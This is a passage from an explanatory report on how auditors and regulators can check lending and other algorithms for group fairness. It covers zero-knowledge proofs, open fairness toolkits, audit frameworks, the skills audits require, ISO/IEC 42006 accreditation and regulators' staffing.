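A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Uddin and colleagues used one to measure the gap in approval rates between white and nonwhite mortgage applicants:

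1. The bank creates a pair of digital keys that work only for one version of its model, and gives the examiner the key for checking proofs.
2. The agreed random number selects the applications.
3. Software turns the whole calculation, from scoring each applicant to counting approvals in each group, into a set of equations.
4. The bank uses its secret data and model to compute a proof that the equations hold.
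5. The examiner's software checks the proof and receives the group counts, but no applicant's record and none of the model's parameters.

Checking the proof can be much faster than repeating the original calculation. Many systems turn the equations into polynomials and test them at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 can agree at no more than 1,000 points. If the point is drawn from 18 quintillion possibilities, a false equation has about a one in 18 quadrillion chance of passing.

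The researchers tested 32,768 real applications from 2022 in 32 batches. The proofs gave a gap of 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the full test set of 102,477 applications. Their model was very simple, with only four inputs. When they retrained it, the old version's proof correctly failed the check with the new version's key. But an examiner can't yet independently confirm that the key matches the copy of the model the bank supplies, so replaying real decisions is still necessary.

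One batch failed at first because of a single impossible loan-to-value figure, probably a code for missing data. After the researchers capped extreme values throughout the data, the gap in the full test set fell from 9.1 points to 6.5. A mathematically valid proof of the 9.1-point gap would still have been based on bad data.

### How large a model the proofs can handle

| Experiment | What it proved | Largest model | Time to create the proof | Time to check it |
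|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Approvals by group among selected applicants | 4 inputs | About 2 minutes for all 32 batches | Under 2 seconds |
| Zhang and colleagues | A fairness score | 47 million parameters | Nearly 6 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private* | That small changes to one input don't change the prediction | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |

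Zhang and colleagues handled a model with 47 million parameters on a laptop because their proof calculates a score from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the groups, without running the model on any applicants. The older method in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024) tests the model's decisions on a set of people. Zhang and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that this method would need 115 days for a model of similar size.

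The score is a very loose upper limit on the gap in approval rates. No gap can exceed 1 (100 percentage points), yet a simple model with a gap of 0.19 scored 10.3. On the same data, two neural networks with gaps of 0.095 and 0.007 scored 57 and 55, so an auditor who saw only the scores would think they were about equally fair. For now, the proof of actual approval counts is more useful, although it is slower.

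Large language models are even harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that took 15 minutes to prove that a single answer came from a particular model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, proving one answer for each of 1,000 test applicants would take more than ten days.

Proofs can also cover how a firm trained its model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system that proves a decision tree was trained under a fairness constraint while keeping the tree and the data secret. It notes that training is much harder to prove than a single prediction. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses proofs of training for language models.

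### Which safeguards need a cryptographer

| Safeguard | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|
| Drawing the sample | A non-specialist |
| Comparing records with an outside source | A financial auditor |
| Checking fingerprints | Anyone who can run a standard program |
| Replaying decisions | A software engineer |
| Repeating the audit after an update | Whoever did the first audit |
| Property attestation | Cryptographers to design and review it |
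| Zero-knowledge fairness proof | Cryptographers to design and review it, and someone who understands fairness measures to choose what it should prove |

A fix to the data can be harder to check than a mathematical fix if the records must stay secret, though it is usually easier. An auditor who can read the records can simply count those from group B, but counting them without revealing them takes a cryptographic protocol. A software engineer with the scores and the decision log can replay a mathematical fix such as group-specific thresholds.

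Cryptography can't replace an auditor's judgement. Uddin and colleagues point out that a digital signature can prove that a named reviewer approved a model, but not that the reviewer examined it properly.

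## Finding the software and the expertise

An auditor can do most of the calculations in an audit with free software. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Ojewale, Steed and colleagues collected 390 tools for auditing AI systems, including checklists and guides as well as programs. They also interviewed 35 people who carry out audits or build tools for them. About 190 of the tools help auditors set standards and about 120 measure a model's performance, but only two help auditors communicate results.

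They found no tools made for managing or cleaning the data in an audit, although several interviewees wanted them. A government auditor said that "90% of the work is figuring out what different tables are", what their columns mean and whether it makes sense to join them. When checking a data fix, counting the lender's B applicants takes seconds, but someone first has to find out which column records the group, and whether a status code of 4 means the lender refused the applicant or the applicant withdrew. The search covered mostly English-language tools and ended in September 2023, so newer ones may have filled part of the gap.

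| Task | Examples | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe a dataset | Datasheets; Facets, a Google program that draws charts of a dataset | Find a benchmark and learn what each column means |
| Measure group differences | Fairlearn, Aequitas, Fairness Indicators | Choose the groups and the measure |
| Apply a fairness method | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, Aequitas | Decide whether the method suits the cause of the bias |
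| Keep audit records | Model cards, which summarise a model's purpose and performance; Weights & Biases, which logs training results | Decide what the firm should record |

### The main open packages

Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas are free packages for the Python programming language. Fairlearn grew out of a Microsoft Research project, and AI Fairness 360 came from IBM. Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions* compares the latest releases, as of June 2026, of these three packages and several other tools.

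| Package | What goes in | What comes out | Latest release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | Labels, predictions and each person's group | Any chosen measure for each group, charts, and models adjusted for fairness | June 2026 |
| AI Fairness 360 | A dataset or a model's predictions, with the groups marked | Measures of bias with explanations, and adjusted data, models or predictions | April 2024 |
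| Aequitas | A table with each person's label, score and group | Selection and error rates for each group, charts, and adjusted models | February 2026 |
| Fairness Indicators | Predictions, usually from a system built with Google's TensorFlow | Results for each group, with monitoring over time | June 2026 |

AI Fairness 360 still has a broad range of methods, but its upkeep has slowed. Ecosyste.ms' *aif360*, a page that tracks the project, recorded 210 open issues and only two code changes in a year, despite more than 21,000 downloads in a month. The package supports Python 3.8 to 3.11, while Fairlearn requires 3.11 or later, so an auditor running both together must use 3.11. For a new outcome audit, Fairlearn or Aequitas is the safer choice. To check a fix the firm made with AI Fairness 360, the auditor should install the version the firm used.

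No newer tool has replaced these packages for every task. Fairness Indicators suits firms that already use TensorFlow, and Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox builds on Fairlearn. Google's What-If Tool, once a popular way to explore a model without much programming, has had no release since 2021.

The packages leave the most important choices to the user. Fairlearn's developers have no concrete plans to add detection of bias in datasets, and they offer no automated help with choosing a fairness method. They point out that better data collection may help more than adjusting a model. The user has to name the groups at risk, according to the project description reproduced by Ecosyste.ms. IBM's developers admit that the number of measures and methods in AI Fairness 360 may be confusing, and they provide guidance on choosing between them.

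Even a correct calculation can mislead someone who picks the wrong measure. PyPI's *Aequitas*, the package's download page, defines two measures with similar names. "Predicted prevalence" is the selection rate. "Predicted positive rate" is a group's share of all the favourable predictions. Suppose a model approves the same people as the loan officers did in the repaired file:

| | Group A | Group B | B divided by A |
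|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted prevalence | 4,800 / 8,000 = 60% | 800 / 2,000 = 40% | 0.67 |
| Predicted positive rate | 4,800 / 5,600 = 86% | 800 / 5,600 = 14% | 0.17 |

An auditor who wanted the impact ratio but chose the second measure would greatly overstate the gap, mainly because fewer people from group B applied. That measure would be 0.25 even if the approval rates were equal. A simple way to catch such mistakes is to work out one result by hand before trusting the rest.

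Some packages can also help an auditor test the firm's choice of method. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) describes an extension of Aequitas that runs several fairness methods on the same data, so the auditor can see whether an alternative would have left a smaller gap. The extension can save the transformed data, models and predictions from each run. Oracle's Guardian AI package has been designed to avoid levelling down since a 2024 update, according to the company's *Release Notes*.

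### What firms record

Software can log fairness measures automatically, but few developers seem to use it for that. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) studied 85 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed some interest in responsible AI in their code or discussions. They counted 5,733 calls to 20 specialist packages, of which 89% were for privacy and 2% (118) were for fairness. The projects logged ordinary performance figures, but not measures of fairness between groups.

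The number of calls is a crude measure of effort, because privacy tools may need more of them and public projects may differ from a bank's private code. But the missing logs would be a problem for any auditor who arrives after training ends. The lender could avoid this problem by saving a short record of every training run, with the model's fingerprint, the random seed, and each group's size, selection rate and error rates.

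### What developers asked for

Researchers have mostly studied mathematical methods, while developers have focused on their data. Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies and surveyed another 267 practitioners. Most interviewees said their teams considered the training data the most important place to intervene. In the survey, 21% of respondents said their teams had tried to correct a fairness problem they had found. The most common approach in this group was collecting more training data, which 73% had tried.

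Collecting data was often guesswork. One developer said it took two weeks to find out whether a new batch had helped, and that the team's estimates of how much data it needed were often wrong. Two-thirds of respondents thought a tool for estimating that amount would be very useful. The same developer described a system that misidentified major celebrities from some countries. The team had trouble adding the right pictures because nobody on it knew what all these celebrities looked like. The lender could have the same difficulty if nobody on its staff knew which kinds of B applicants were missing from its file.

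Some interviewees wanted to audit the whole system and not just the model. An image captioning system often described female doctors as nurses, and its developers solved the problem by replacing both words with "healthcare professional". This fix involved neither collecting data nor applying a mathematical fairness method. An auditor who inspected only the training file and the model would have missed it, but would have seen it immediately by testing the finished captions.

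Holstein and colleagues recruited people through contacts and sought out teams whose products had already attracted bad press, so the interviewees were probably more interested in fairness than most developers. Even so, only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave fairness a lot of priority, and 36% said their team gave it none.

### How people use the tools

Later studies looked at how people try to use fairness software. Deng, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, asked practitioners to think aloud as they worked, then ran a survey. *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering* (2025) reviews interviews with 11 practitioners in which beginners struggled with the tools and users wanted built-in teaching material. It also covers a study by Richardson and colleagues, in which feedback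 from 20 practitioners showed that the tools needed to handle more kinds of model and fit better into everyday work.

Convenience affects whether people use the tools. *From Expectation to Habit* (2024) used a questionnaire based on a standard theory of technology adoption and found that habit was one reason practitioners adopted fairness toolkits. A firm may therefore get more use from a basic check that runs whenever someone trains a model than from a sophisticated package that engineers must remember to open.

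People without technical training can find a disparity without understanding how the software measured it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a fairness dashboard to 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed a job recommendation system's results for 10,000 artificial candidates, with biases that the researchers had planted. Most participants identified the most disadvantaged group. Time spent on the task was the only significant predictor of success.

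The participants did much worse on a test of what the measures meant. The median score was 40% before they used the dashboard and 43% afterwards. People who already felt familiar with the subject thought they understood more, but their confidence didn't match their scores. A non-specialist can often see which group is doing worst, which is encouraging for simple outcome audits. But the low test scores are a reason for caution about letting the same person choose the measure or decide whether a fix worked. Most engineers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment didn't follow technical guidance either, so the difficulty isn't limited to lay people.

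Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*. They found that companies now use toolkits and guidelines more widely and have made responsible AI work more routine, but staff often still lack the expertise, training and organisational support they need. The evidence comes mainly from what people told researchers, so it is better for identifying common problems than for showing which kind of training would solve them. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

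### Methods for organising a process audit

An auditor with software for individual checks still has to decide what order to do them in and when to stop. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners, of whom 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standard framework for the whole audit.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Andrew Smart and colleagues proposed one for companies in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). It has five stages, abbreviated as SMACTR:

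| Stage | What the auditors do | What this could mean for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Review the system's purpose and possible harms | Decide whether wrongly refusing B applicants is the main concern |
| Mapping | Identify who builds the system and whom it affects | Find out which officers labelled the applications |
| Artifact collection | Gather documents about the data and model | Obtain datasheets, model cards and training logs |
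| Testing | Look for failures and judge how serious they are | Compare error rates, including those for B women |
| Reflection | Agree on a plan to reduce the risks, and record it | Correct the labels, delay the launch or abandon the model |

The framework lets auditors see the code, question its makers and stop a harmful product before launch. Its weakness is that the company employs the auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, a later paper on outside auditors, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) warn that companies can suppress unwelcome findings or direct auditors to the problems that are easiest to measure. Internal auditors should therefore report to someone other than the manager responsible for launching the model.

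Another approach is to attach a fairness check to each step of development. For the lender, the checks could be:

1. Before collecting data, ask whether loan officers' approvals are the right thing to predict.
2. During collection, compare the new B applicants with the target population each week, while it is still cheap to look elsewhere.
3. During labelling, give officers some applications twice, with only the signs of group membership changed.
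4. During training, log the results for each group and every run.
5. Before launch, test the whole system, including the thresholds and any rules that staff apply afterwards.
6. After launch, look for changes in the mix of applicants and in how often staff overrule the model.

Holstein and colleagues interviewed an engineer working on automated essay marking who had an idea similar to the third check. The engineer wanted to rewrite an essay in another group's style without changing its content, and see whether human markers scored it differently. Checking each step makes it easier to find where unfairness enters. But the finished system can fail even when every step passes separately, so the fifth check is still necessary.

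The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK wrote a guide for public auditors, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020. It covers project management, data, model development, the model in use, and evaluation, including fairness. Its catalogue of questions suits an auditor who knows how to examine a government programme but has never examined a model. The questions help that auditor decide when to bring in a specialist, though they can't replace one.

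### How the Netherlands audited nine government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks government spending and performance, built its own framework for auditing algorithms in 2021. It has five parts: governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, general computer controls, and ethics. The court then used it to examine nine algorithms and reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three met all the basic requirements.

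The police used one of the other six to predict where and when crime was likely. The auditors found that the police didn't check it for bias. The national identity data office used another, developed by an outside supplier, to judge the quality of passport photographs, and couldn't independently verify that it worked correctly. As in the Bridges case, a public body was relying on software whose fairness it hadn't established for itself.

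Auditors can find failures like these by reading contracts and asking officials for test results, without understanding how the police model calculates a risk. But if nobody has checked the model for bias, auditors still don't know whether it is biased. To find out, they would need data on its predictions and on crimes, including crimes the police never recorded. The framework is therefore more useful for showing that an organisation hasn't done its job than for measuring the harm.

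In *Code & conduct*, a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Groves (2024) names the Dutch court among the few national bodies that can audit certain algorithms. Groves adds that these bodies have used their powers sparingly. Nine algorithms are enough to test a framework, but are a small part of what a modern government runs.

### The skills each stage needs

One person rarely has every skill an audit requires, and most stages don't need a machine learning specialist.

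| Stage | Skills | Who might have them |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to examine | Discrimination law and knowledge of the industry | A regulator's existing staff |
| Obtaining records | Legal powers, contracts and databases | A lawyer and a data engineer |
| Checking representativeness | Arithmetic, with statistics for complicated samples | An auditor, with help from a statistician |
| Checking labels | Knowledge of what the label is meant to record | Experienced loan officers, doctors or recruiters |
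| Measuring outcomes | Rates, margins of error and choice of comparison | A data analyst |
| Checking a fairness method | Machine learning and the conflicts between fairness measures | A specialist |
| Confirming the model in use | Sampling, software and version records | A financial auditor and a software engineer |
| Reporting the results | Clear writing and contact with the people affected | The lead auditor |

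Checking the labels often requires the rarest combination of skills, statistics and knowledge of the field. A statistician can calculate that blind reviewers approved 15 percentage points more of group B, but an experienced loan officer may be better at explaining why. Checking the hospital algorithm in Obermeyer and colleagues' study required someone who understood that spending on patients is a poor measure of how sick they are.

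In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues propose that the US government pay for training in four areas: technical skills, the effects of digital systems on society, qualitative research, and working with communities. Qualitative research includes interviewing staff and tracing who made a decision. In the lender's case, an interviewer might learn that officers had an unwritten rule about applicants from one neighbourhood. A fairness package would miss this rule unless someone thought to test for it.

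### Hiring, sharing or buying expertise

A regulator that audits models every month should hire its own specialists, who can learn the industry and follow up on a firm's promises. A small agency may not have enough work for them. Suppose eight agencies each need a machine learning specialist for 40 days a year. Together they need 320 days, or about one and a half full-time jobs, so a shared team of two could serve all eight. If each agency hired separately, they would need eight part-time specialists, who would mostly work alone.

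Since 2020, France has had a shared unit called PEReN, a team of government data scientists that helps several regulators examine digital platforms. Cohen and colleagues want a similar federal board in the United States, which would develop methods, advise agencies and supervise the most important platforms on site. They also propose a second board to oversee the auditors. Their plan is not evidence that such a board would work. A shared unit can become a bottleneck, and its data scientists may know little about lending, so the agency still needs its own industry experts.

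An outside monitor can assemble a team for a single case. Upstart's monitor combined lawyers with statistical specialists, a team that would be expensive to keep on staff for occasional use. But the agreement appointing the monitor has to give it data and enough time, and specify who settles disputes. Meta's reviewer received only totals, which limited how much its skill could help.

Academics and journalists can add expertise that a regulator doesn't have to pay for, but they take legal risks. Some auditors told Ojewale and colleagues that they feared prosecution under US computer crime law for collecting data from websites against the owners' terms. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data donated by users. A regulator could get more help from outsiders by protecting good-faith research, which may cost less than hiring another team.

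### What accreditation requires

Anyone can call themselves an algorithm auditor. Groves wrote in 2024 that the technology sector had no formal standards of practice, certification schemes or professional bodies for such audits. Researchers interviewed auditors and other experts about New York City's hiring law for the study behind Groves's report. The law gave auditors a standard test but left them unsure of their role, and they often struggled to get data.

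An international standard has since filled part of this gap. The standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025. It sets requirements for companies that certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, roles and procedures that an organisation uses to control its AI. The arrangement has three levels:

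1. An accreditation body checks that the certification company is competent and impartial.
2. The certification company audits an organisation's management system.
3. The organisation applies that system to its models.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems. The certification company must use a team that understands AI as well as auditing, and allow enough time for the work. Under the general standard, it can't sell advice on management systems. It also has to keep anyone who has advised a client out of that client's audit, normally for at least two years. These rules address the conflict of interest between advising and auditing, but the client still chooses and pays the certification company, which creates another.

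A certificate is also easy to misread. The auditors check whether the lender has procedures for assessing data quality and the effects of its models, and whether staff follow them. They don't certify that approval or error rates for groups A and B are close. A lender could have excellent procedures, decide that a 20-point gap was acceptable, and keep its certificate. A customer or regulator who wants to know about the gap would also need an outcome audit.

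Accreditation matters less where the law lets firms check their own systems. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, developers of credit scoring and recruitment systems assess their own compliance. The lender could therefore meet its duty to assess the model without hiring an accredited auditor, and an independent check would depend on a regulator deciding to investigate.

### Whether regulators have the capacity

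Raji, Xu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that US regulators lacked the capacity to do their own audits of algorithms. A bill in Congress that year would have given the Federal Trade Commission 75 more staff. The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, requires each country's authorities to have permanent staff who understand AI, data, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. Countries had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025, but several missed the deadline.

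In April 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer lending, sent dismissal notices to nearly 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees. A judge halted the dismissals within days, and the dispute was still in court at the end of the year. An agency in that position would struggle to inspect many lenders' data, even if the counting were simple.

An agency can have enough experts and still fail to use them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had long tested facial recognition, but as Raji, Xu and colleagues point out, it didn't measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests until 2019. It had the skill to do so much earlier. In New York City, the department enforcing the city's hiring law didn't consult technical experts in another city office. A regulator can reduce this risk by writing down which findings require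 a specialist's opinion, such as a missing group or a fairness method that changes thresholds, and by making someone responsible for getting that opinion before the case closes.
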